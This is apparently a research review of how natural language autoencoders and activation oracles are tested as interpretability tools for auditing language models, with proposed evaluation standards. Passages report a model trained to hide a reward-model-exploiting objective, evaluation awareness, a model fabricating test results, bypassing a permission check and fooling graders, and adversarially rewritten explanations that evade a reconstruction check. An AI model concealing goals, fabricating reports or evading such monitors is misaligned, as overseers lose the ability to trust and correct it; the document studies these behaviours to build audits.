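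During the same training, the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly flat for their Claude NLAs, although they had thought training might reduce it. Lek and colleagues used smaller target models, a different judge and summaries written by a Qwen model instead of Claude. The summaries can't fully explain the different results, because plausibility also fell in the initialization study's ordinary run, which used Claude's summaries. The FVE and a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects both rose during training, and their correlations were between 0.78 and 0.96. Two quantities that rise over time will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation.

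### Information that the reward misses

An explanation can also contain true information that earns no reward. Lek and colleagues show this for the case where the activation H and the reconstructor's guess u both have length 1, as in their NLAs. The squared distance is then

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

An explanation usually fits many activations. If their average is μ, the expected loss is 2 − 2 μ·u. It is lowest when u points in the same direction as μ, which gives

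best loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible loss therefore depends only on the length of the average vector. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. Their average is zero, so the best loss without an explanation is 2. The explanation "horizontal" leaves right and left, whose average is also zero, so the best loss stays at 2. The explanation "right or up" leaves right and up, whose average (½, ½) has length 0.71, so the best loss falls to 0.59. Both explanations halve the number of possibilities and so provide one bit of information, but only "right or up" earns a higher reward.

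Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to estimate the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. The explanation "horizontal" helps because it rules out up. The reward combines the errors over many noise levels. With very little noise, the copy already reveals the activation, so the explanation makes no difference. With pure noise, only the average matters, as before. Over the whole range, the reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 nats higher than for an uninformative explanation, which equals the one bit of information "horizontal" provides.

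| Target model | Training | True continuation chosen | Claims without support | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Original | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Original | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

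Flow-NLA kept nearly all of the usefulness and reduced the unsupported claims, but well over half of all claims were still unsupported. It isn't clear that correcting the blind spot caused the improvement. The blind spot leaves some true information unrewarded, which doesn't explain why training should favour false claims. Flow-NLA also differs in other ways, including the reconstructor's warm start. Lek and colleagues write that their new reward may still favour unsupported wording.

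### Evidence that verbalizers read the vector

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave verbalizers vectors that no text had produced. They recorded a target model's activations for single words and combined them by arithmetic, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", which should give something close to "queen". They tested 30,176 such combinations on each of four released NLAs. Explanations named the target word ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word ("man").

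The verbalizer might have produced "queen" by association with "woman". To check this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues selected the cases in which the activation for "woman" alone, or for the equivalent word in other examples, never led to the target word. In these cases, the verbalizer still produced the target word from the combined vector 77% to 82% of the time. This is strong evidence that the verbalizer reads the vector, although the test covers only simple relations between common words.

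A version of the Taboo test rules out text inversion more directly. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of each of four models, one trained to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. All three versions read the same prompts, which did not contain the secret words. Explanations named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

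Results were weaker for reasoning. Researchers gave three target models about 900 competition maths problems, told them to answer immediately, and ran the verbalizer on the last activation before the answer. Gemma 3 27B got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. For those 45, the explanations mentioned its answer 84% of the time but singled it out from other numbers only 42% of the time, and 16% contained anything like a coherent chain of reasoning. For the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, the explanations mentioned its answer 47% of the time and never singled it out. Gemma may not have settled on an answer by the layer that the verbalizer reads, so some of these failures may not come from the verbalizer.

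Even the coherent explanations could be guesses. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations using only the maths problems, not the activations. The reconstructor did as well with the best of ten imitations as with the real explanation, though it usually did worse with a single imitation. Choosing the best of ten favours the imitations, but the result shows that good reconstruction is possible without access to the target's reasoning. A verbalizer could recover the problem from the activation, work out a likely solution itself and earn a similar reward.

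### Testing one claim at a time

A high score for a whole explanation is weak evidence about any single sentence in it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. For the released Qwen2.5 7B NLA, the explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Changing a claim lowered this score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The share was 1.6% at a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% at 0.02.

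Dingeto treats the 2% figure as an approximate lower bound because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related check, reconstruction identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed real dependence as often, the true figure would be about 8%, which is still low. Many of the details may not be in the activation, since a linear probe also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject.

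*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen3.6 27B, seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the themes lowered it by 0.072. About 90% of those details were false, so the reconstructor apparently relied on false ones. But the method changed many details at once, and some replacements also changed the subject. Replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", for example, turns a text about maps into one about payments. So a false name can indicate the right theme, and changing a single detail may leave the theme intact.

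The post also reports a remedy, an added reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. The reward raised the share of such details from 12% to 42%, and the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Reconstruction therefore did not require the false details. However, the reward counts exact matches with the source text, so it directly encourages text inversion.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes with known facts. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction in the affected parts of the text fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims continued to matter, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. The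 result shows that private codes can arise in standard training and that a separately trained reconstructor can reveal them. However, these toy systems wrote in fixed templates, and the result doesn't show that large NLAs use similar codes.

Dingeto's own solution, RECAP, changes the target model. It adds linear classifiers during the target's training that have to read chosen facts from its activations, which encourages the target to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial scenes, the private codes disappeared and new verbalizers reported the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia 160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, only 44% to 46% of the verbalizer's claims about the chosen content were true, compared with almost none without RECAP. An auditor who receives a finished model would have to retrain it to use this method.

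### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property of an explanation. They imagine an explanation that links a state to apologetic words, such as "unfortunately", and adds that the model is using that state to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words to find the right activation. If so, deleting the statement about bad news would not change the score, and replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not change it either. If the statement does raise the score, it does so by moving the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

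They contrast this with an experiment that asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had proposed that the model first represents "Texas" and then uses it to find "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have shown that the proposed role was wrong, but a reconstruction score can't, because it compares vectors and doesn't measure what the target does next.

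The argument matters because of how people may read NLA output. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents the method as one that "does speak for itself—literally". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful and check their main findings with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available where people most want to use NLAs, such as for finding hidden goals or a model's private belief that it is being tested. Experiments can show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state might represent only the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

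Denamganaï's experiments support the distinction between identifying and describing, at least for facts about the source text. The NLA explanations identified the conversation but gave little help in deciding what was true of it. Readers used the explanations to choose the true description of a conversation from several candidates, and were scored on a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. For Qwen2.5 7B, scores were 58% to 74% when the false descriptions came from other conversations. When the false descriptions differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a language model reading the explanation scored 12%.

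The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that the descriptive words do have effects. Changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the vector enough to change the target's answers, which would be surprising if the word were unrelated to the target's state. The reconstructor also starts as a copy of the target and learns from ordinary English summaries, so it somewhat tends to interpret words by their usual meaning. This may be why deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones.

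Šekrst and Geld accept that the words have effects but point out that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the steering result has a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that penalizes even numbers. The target would then change its answer whether or not its original state was a belief about rewards. This objection is sound, but the reply still shows that NLAs make such experiments easier. Šekrst and Geld propose editing a descriptive claim and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the vector doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, researchers can steer the target with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

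## 2026: whether explanations tell an auditor more than the transcript does

An explanation can depend on its activation and be true but still be useless to an auditor. Auditors investigating a model's behaviour usually have the transcript, the full text that the model read and wrote, and gain nothing from an explanation that repeats it. The last test therefore compares auditors who have both the explainer and the transcript with auditors who have only the transcript. Researchers call the difference in their results uplift. In two comparisons from 2026, both with AI agents as auditors, an NLA helped to find the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model, but no explainer helped to predict what drives ordinary behaviour.

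Let T be the transcript, E the explanation and Y the fact the auditor wants to know. The explanation adds

I(Y;E|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,E)

The target computes its activations from the transcript, so a person who could repeat that computation would learn nothing from any explanation. Real auditors can't, so an explanation can still help them find out what the target has learned or how it interprets the text. But they can also believe false claims in the explanation, so their results may get worse even when it contains new information.

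### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 similar to the model built for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Language models often learn from the scores of a reward model, which is a model that imitates human ratings. The developers first trained this Haiku on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why. An auditor wins by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

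In the earlier study, three of four human teams found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. If ten runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, compared with at most 26% if each had a chance below 3%. The auditor would still have to recognize a correct report among the ten.

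The NLA's benefit depended on which training data agents could search. When they could search all of it, they won more often with an NLA. When they could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, they usually found those documents quickly and the NLA gave no benefit. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit they had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

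The NLA in this audit started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its verbalizer had learned the invented documents too. When it named the Oxford study, that detail may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor can use the clue either way, since the copy's knowledge came from the target, but the win rate alone doesn't show that the activation contained the clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out knowledge latent in the audited model. One piece of evidence that the activations mattered is that an NLA for a later layer, which would have started with the same knowledge, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 run on the same prompts.

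Two choices may have made the benchmark easier for the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know to choose that layer. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This change seems fair and could also have helped agents with sparse autoencoders, but those agents did not reliably improve.

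### CHIVE: predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explainers on behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen had also led the original work on activation oracles. The group built CHIVE, a system that finds surprising behaviour and investigates its causes:

1. It samples 30 responses to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
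2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and selects unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An agent tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt. For each one, it samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

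Karvonen and colleagues base the correct answers on the measured effects of the edits rather than on the agent's explanations, some of which are probably incomplete or wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they exclude cases in between. This gap is useful because the difference between two rates, each based on 30 responses, has a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims are plausible, since the investigating agent thought those edits were worth trying.

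A second agent then reads the original transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some of these agents can also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, the agent chooses a passage and asks a question about the activations in that passage. With an NLA, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description of the activation at each one. With a sparse autoencoder, it gets the labels of the 15 most active features at each chosen token. The agents can't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment they are supposed to predict.

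On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC scores were:

| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two significantly lowered Gemini's. For Opus 4.8, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. An AUROC of 0.81 on this many claims has a standard error of about 0.012, and the error is usually smaller for a difference between two agents that judge the same claims. The study could therefore have missed a gain of 0.01 or 0.02, but probably not a much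 larger one.

The result was the same for Qwen3 8B, with and without written reasoning, and for a larger set of 4,433 claims about Gemma that included vague or unreliable cases. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but it did not succeed. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there was, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

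### Why the tools did not help

Each tool changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, usually towards "the edit has no effect", so the agents did not simply disregard the tools. With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for an overall drop of about two points.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lack of uplift to missing statements about causes. The tools almost always described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change. But when another model checked the NLA's output for each of 479 true claims, it found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three (0.6%). Searching the explanations of every token in the transcript raised this to 1.2%, so the problem wasn't just that the agents had looked in the wrong places. jaisood's *Natural Language Autoencoders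 can verbalize influence* reaches a similar conclusion about two released NLAs, which can name an influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome.

Weaker clues were common. The NLA's output contained some support for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, these clues predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly all the useful information in them was already in the transcript.

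Two of the paper's examples show how the same kind of evidence can help or mislead. Asked for a small model to build a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's explanations never mentioned whether a model can generate text, so the agent correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. In the other example, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent concluded that changing the default would have no effect and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32, but the edit did stop the behaviour.

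In the MiniLM case, the agent based its conclusion on an omission in the explanations. But explanations almost always leave out causes, including real ones, so an omission is weak evidence that an edit won't matter. This may be why the tools so often moved answers towards "no effect".

None of this shows that the explainers ignored their activations. An explanation of the randomNum case could correctly report that Gemma was thinking about a number between "min" and "max" without revealing what Gemma would write if the parameters had other names, because that depends on how its weights respond to a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

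They also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. The model trained on claims about itself did not do better in either case. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found such an advantage for the same pair of models, but in a narrower setting where researchers plant a hint in the prompt.

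### Planted and natural behaviour

The two studies gave different results partly because planted behaviour is easier to spot in activations. Training a model on a narrow secret tends to leave traces of the secret even when the prompt is unrelated. In the Taboo test, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the model starts its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. In the Haiku audit, a mention of reward-model bias in the explanation of an omelette recipe would stand out in the same way. In CHIVE, the cause is something in the prompt, such as the name "max", so the transcript-only agent can see it too.

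The tasks also differ, since the Haiku auditor has to come up with an explanation, while the CHIVE agent has to judge one it receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Those explanations led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

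Karvonen and colleagues doubt that an NLA was needed to think of this. They described the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training ended before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for five possible causes. The true cause was among the first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts for Opus 4.1 and 6 of 10 for Opus 4.5. In three other cases from the NLA paper, the true cause was among the first three guesses in at least 8 of 10 attempts. They knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, these were some of the best public examples of hypotheses from an NLA, and a model could often produce them without one.

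### Explainers in system cards

Anthropic uses NLAs in the safety tests it reports in a new model's system card, to look for thoughts that the model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. For Opus 4.6, NLA explanations indicated such a suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared these NLA rates with how often the model said it suspected a test, but another model reading the same transcripts might also have recognized a benchmark. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the NLA rates fell or stayed the same, as a transcript reader's suspicions probably would too. Their steering experiment is better evidence because adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the NLA rate even on benchmarks where the model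 never mentioned being tested. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept when researchers insert it, but not that the model believes it is being tested during an ordinary test.

In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) defend using explainers to study internal states where nobody can check the answer. They argue that no other method provides evidence about these states, and that complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations than the simple mistakes in CHIVE. They also argue that many findings in system cards concern what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour, but acknowledge that such findings often imply a cause. For example, the finding that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check otherwise. They therefore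 treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what an investigator could have concluded from the transcript alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, doesn't test whether explanations tell an auditor more than the transcript does in its analysis of model internals. A Claude-based investigator with an NLA examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In one, the model reported that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA explanations indicated that the model knew it had made this up. A reader could discover the fabrication from the transcript, so the explanations add only the claim that the model knew about it. But the verbalizer,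 rather than the model, might have inferred the fabrication from the information in the activation.

Anthropic turned such findings into scores for the later Mythos 5.2, using a method described in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge gives a score of 6 or more out of 10 if the tools' output connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But CHIVE found that NLA output almost never states causal claims like this, so the investigator or the judge may have inferred the connection. Scoring the same transcripts without the tools would show how much the tools add, and removing the signs of a test from the prompts would show whether the model chooses differently.

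## A set of tests to require of an explainer

An explainer can read its vector and still invent details, repeat the source text or miss the concept an auditor is looking for. No single test detects all of these failures, so a standard has to combine several. The nine tests in the table below have precedents in published research. The pass marks, the matching of tests to claims and the reporting list are new proposals, as is the use of a randomized target for explainers that write free text.

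### Nine tests

| Test | Failure it detects | What counts as passing | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate outputs across inputs | The explainer writes the same text for every vector | With random word choice turned off, outputs repeat no more often than the right answers do | Whether varied outputs depend on the vector |
| Question-only baseline | Answers come from the question or the explainer's own knowledge | The explainer clearly beats the best model that has the question but no vector | Whether the explainer used the vector only to identify the subject |
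| Swapped-vector test | Answers don't depend on the vector | The score falls clearly when a matched vector from another input replaces the right one | Whether the answers are true or go beyond the source text |
| Text-only baseline | The explanation adds nothing to the source text | A reader with the text and the explanation clearly beats a reader with only the text | Whether the explainer reads the vector |
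| Planted facts on which target and explainer disagree | The explainer reports its own knowledge as the target's | Answers match the target's facts, and stop matching for a target that lacks them | Whether the explainer can read facts that nobody planted |
| Randomized target | Structure in the text passes for something the target learned | Success on questions about learned facts disappears when the target's weights are random | Whether explanations of the trained target are true |
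| Linear probe on the same vectors | The explainer misses information that the vector contains | The explainer does at least as well as the probe on new texts | Whether the target uses the information |
| Support for each claim | The explainer invents details | Claims have support far more often in their own source text than in a matched one, and contradictions are rare | Whether claims about hidden computation are true |
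| Recall for each concept | The explainer has a blind spot for one concept | Recall is similar for all tested concepts, including the one under suspicion | Whether blind spots exist for untested concepts |

"Clearly" means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Testers should also decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter, because with enough vectors even a useless half-point gain will pass.

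Which of the nine tests an explainer has to pass depends on how it is used. To support the claim that it reads its vectors, it has to pass the question-only and swapped-vector tests. If researchers claim that it reveals something the transcript doesn't, it also has to beat the text-only baseline. Claims about what the target learned in training require the tests with planted facts and a randomized target. An auditor who reports finding no sign of a hidden goal needs an explainer with good recall for that kind of goal, because an explainer that can't detect such goals would lead to the same report.

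### Getting a fair result from each test

Duplicate outputs are a warning sign that is easy to check but ambiguous. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels that human experts wrote after seeing when each sparse autoencoder feature was active. The experts reused short labels for distinct features, so repetition may only mean that descriptions are too coarse. A swapped-vector test can distinguish a coarse explainer from one that ignores its vector, because the coarse explainer will change its output when the new vector needs a different label.

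The wording of a question can decide whether an oracle passes. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a positive control, a test where the information should be easy to find, using activations from a passage in which the target had already stated its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" Chance may explain part of that difference, and both scores fell short of the preset pass mark of about 10. A question that named the possible answers worked. A failure on a harder case therefore means little unless the same wording succeeds on an easy one. Naming the answers also makes guessing easier, so the question-only baseline has to use the same wording. For yes-or-no questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC, which they found much less sensitive to phrasing than accuracy.

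In a test with planted facts, the explainer must not share the target's knowledge of them. Building the explainer from a different model family is one way to try to ensure this, but it may then be unable to read the target's vectors. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations, it answered 0% to 20% of questions correctly on their six basic tasks, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama explainer. Zhao and colleagues had more success by adding a network that converts activations into a form the other model can use. Their Qwen inverter scored 0.624 on Llama's activations. A simpler method is to teach new facts only to the target, as in PersonaQA, and then repeat the test with a copy of the target that never learned them.

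An explainer trained on an ordinary model may fail on a randomized one just because the activations are unfamiliar. Testers should therefore train a second explainer on the random model, in the same way as the first, as Heap and colleagues did with autoencoders. If the second explainer answers a question as well as the first, success on that question is no evidence that the original target learned anything. For a claim about a late stage of training, such as a hidden objective, the same model before that stage is a better comparison than a random one.

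Probes should also be tested on new data. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes that identified a target's secret word almost perfectly, even while the target answered an unrelated request. They point out that activations from the same trained copies of the model appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have learned to recognize the copy instead of the word. Testers should keep some source texts, and where possible some target models, out of the probe's training, and run a control with random labels.

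A probe can also check an explainer's claims and catch lies that a reconstruction score misses, but only about facts that the target stores in a readable form. Dingeto had an adversary rewrite explanations so that they contained lies but still earned a high reconstruction score. The rewriting removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. A probe still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95 on the Pythia model trained with RECAP, which keeps chosen facts easy to read, but with an AUROC of only 0.51, about chance, on the ordinary version.

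To measure support, Lek and colleagues have a judge mark each claim in an explanation as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the source text. The judge must quote the text for every claim it marks as supported or contradicted. Testers should report contradicted and unsupported claims separately, because a claim the text doesn't mention may still be true of the target's internal state. They should also have the judge compare each explanation with a different, matched text. A claim such as "the passage is informative" will be supported by both texts, so only support above the rate for the matched text counts in the explainer's favour. Dingeto uses mismatched activations in a similar way to set the zero point of the reconstruction score.

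A result from Torrielli and colleagues shows why a judge needs such a control. They asked a judge whether each explanation was about an attack on the target model. In one dataset, the target had instructions to protect an access code, so explanations could count as being about an attack even when nobody was attacking it. The judge accepted 68% to 86% of all explanations in that dataset, and accepted them less often inside the attacks than outside them.

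### Choosing the replacement vectors

Zeros and random noise are the easiest replacement vectors to make and the least informative. No real text produces them, so an explainer may change its output just because the input is unusual. The original activation oracles can't process zeros normally, because they scale every activation to a set length and a vector of zeros can't be scaled to that length. Noise can have the right length but is still easy to recognize. Torrielli and colleagues note that a few coordinates of real activations are very large almost regardless of the text, and random noise lacks this pattern. Leaving out the vector is also unlike anything in training, so the question-only baseline can't replace a swap.

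Real vectors from other inputs are better. They should come from the same target model and layer. If the explainer receives several activations at once, the replacements should all come from one run of the target and stay in order. Testers should also match them to the originals in three ways:

- **Position.** The very large coordinates dominate most at the first token and at separators, so a vector from a full stop is a poor replacement for one from a noun.
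- **Length.** An explainer that takes only the length of the source text from a vector will react to a swap between a short text and a long one.
- **Topic.** Exchanging a ferry for a recipe tests only whether the explainer registers the topic.

The hardest test uses pairs of nearly identical inputs with opposite answers. For example, "Fog stopped the ferry, so Marta took the train" and "Fog stopped the train, so Marta took the ferry" differ only in that "ferry" and "train" are swapped, but the swap changes the answer to "Did Marta travel by rail?" Lek and colleagues' hard-negative separation uses pairs like this.

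The experimenter can also keep the words at the recorded position identical in both cases. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle reported missing information for 59% of phrases from reasoning about complete problems and 78% of phrases from reasoning about incomplete ones. When the researchers inserted the phrases from the complete problems into reasoning about the incomplete ones, the rate was 57%. The difference in wording could therefore explain the whole rise from 59% to 78%, even if the oracle did not detect that information was missing.

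The expected effect of a swap depends on the replacement. Suppose an explainer is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". If it relies entirely on the vector and the replacements' answers are unrelated to the original ones, its score against the original answers should fall to 50%. If every replacement has the opposite answer, the score should fall to 30%. Testers therefore have to record the right answer for each replacement.

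*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) provides a precedent for a carefully controlled swap. To find phrases such as "black hole" in an activation, the paper's method, Concept Lens, generates candidate phrases, derives a vector for each, and ranks them by how well their vectors agree with the activation. The test used pairs of prompts with the same structure but a different unstated concept. In one prompt, for example, the target had to infer "black hole" to name its boundary, the event horizon. Gong and colleagues combined the candidates from both prompts, kept the list and vectors fixed, and replaced only the activation.

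Across five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten 61% to 88% of the time with the right activation, and 1% to 11% of the time with the other prompt's activation. Each prompt contributed at most 25 candidates, so a random ranking would have put the right concept in the top ten at least 20% of the time. The swapped scores were lower than that because the replacement activation shifted the ranking towards the other prompt's concept.

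Gong and colleagues also counted the pairs in which Concept Lens ranked each activation's own concept above the other's. A method that ignored the activation would rank the same concept higher both times and get no pairs right. Concept Lens got 85.5% to 98.5% right. The cases were favourable, though, because the researchers included only pairs in which each prompt had already produced its own concept as a candidate, which left between 98 and 204 of the 1,200 pairs per model. They also used a layer that had shown a clear signal in earlier checks.

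Testers can run the same test on an explainer that writes free text by fixing a list of possible answers and comparing the probability it assigns to each one under the two vectors, much as in the earlier likelihood-ratio estimate.

Even a convincing swap doesn't show that the activation adds information beyond the text. In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues ranked fixed lists of candidate phrases by how likely the target model was to write each one after the prompt. This text-based ranking put the right concept in the top ten 71% to 88% of the time. Concept Lens did so 85% to 98% of the time, but it was scored on its best layer, while the text-based ranking had only one attempt.

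### A worked case with 200 vectors

Suppose a tester asks a yes-or-no question about each of 200 vectors, and half of the right answers are "yes". Each replacement vector comes from a matched text whose answer is unrelated to the original one. The invented results are:

| Input | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and right vector | 140 | 70% |
| Question and swapped vector | 104 | 52% |
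| Question only | 100 | 50% |
| Question and source text | 144 | 72% |

The right vector gives an advantage of 18 percentage points over a swapped one. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The gap is therefore about 3.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance in roughly one test in 5,000. The explainer reads the vector.

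However, there is no evidence that the explainer adds anything beyond what the text provides. It scored two points lower than the text-only model, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 points worse to 7 points better. The test is too small to rule out a modest advantage.

The two models may also be right about different vectors. The text-only model got 56 questions wrong. Given the scores in the table, the explainer could have answered all 56 correctly or none, while a coin toss would get 28 right on average. The tester should report how often the explainer is right when the text-only model is wrong. To measure directly how much the explanation adds to the text, the tester can give a reader both, as in CHIVE.

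### The permutation test

The standard error above is only a quick check, because the same questions appear in both conditions. With real data, a permutation test avoids the assumption that the scores are independent:

1. Divide the 200 vectors into 20 groups of ten, matched for position, length and topic.
2. Within each group, run the explainer on every combination of question and vector. Mark each output by whether it gives the right answer for the question's original vector.
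3. Calculate the accuracy when every question has its original vector.
4. Shuffle the vectors within each group, so that every question gets one vector at random, and calculate the accuracy again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles that are at least as accurate as the original pairing, add one, and divide by 10,001. The result is the p-value.

If the explainer ignores its vectors, the original pairing has no advantage over a random one. The test takes 2,000 runs of the explainer, since each of the 20 groups has 100 combinations. If all ten questions in a group are the same, 200 runs are enough, because the tester can shuffle the right answers among the existing outputs.

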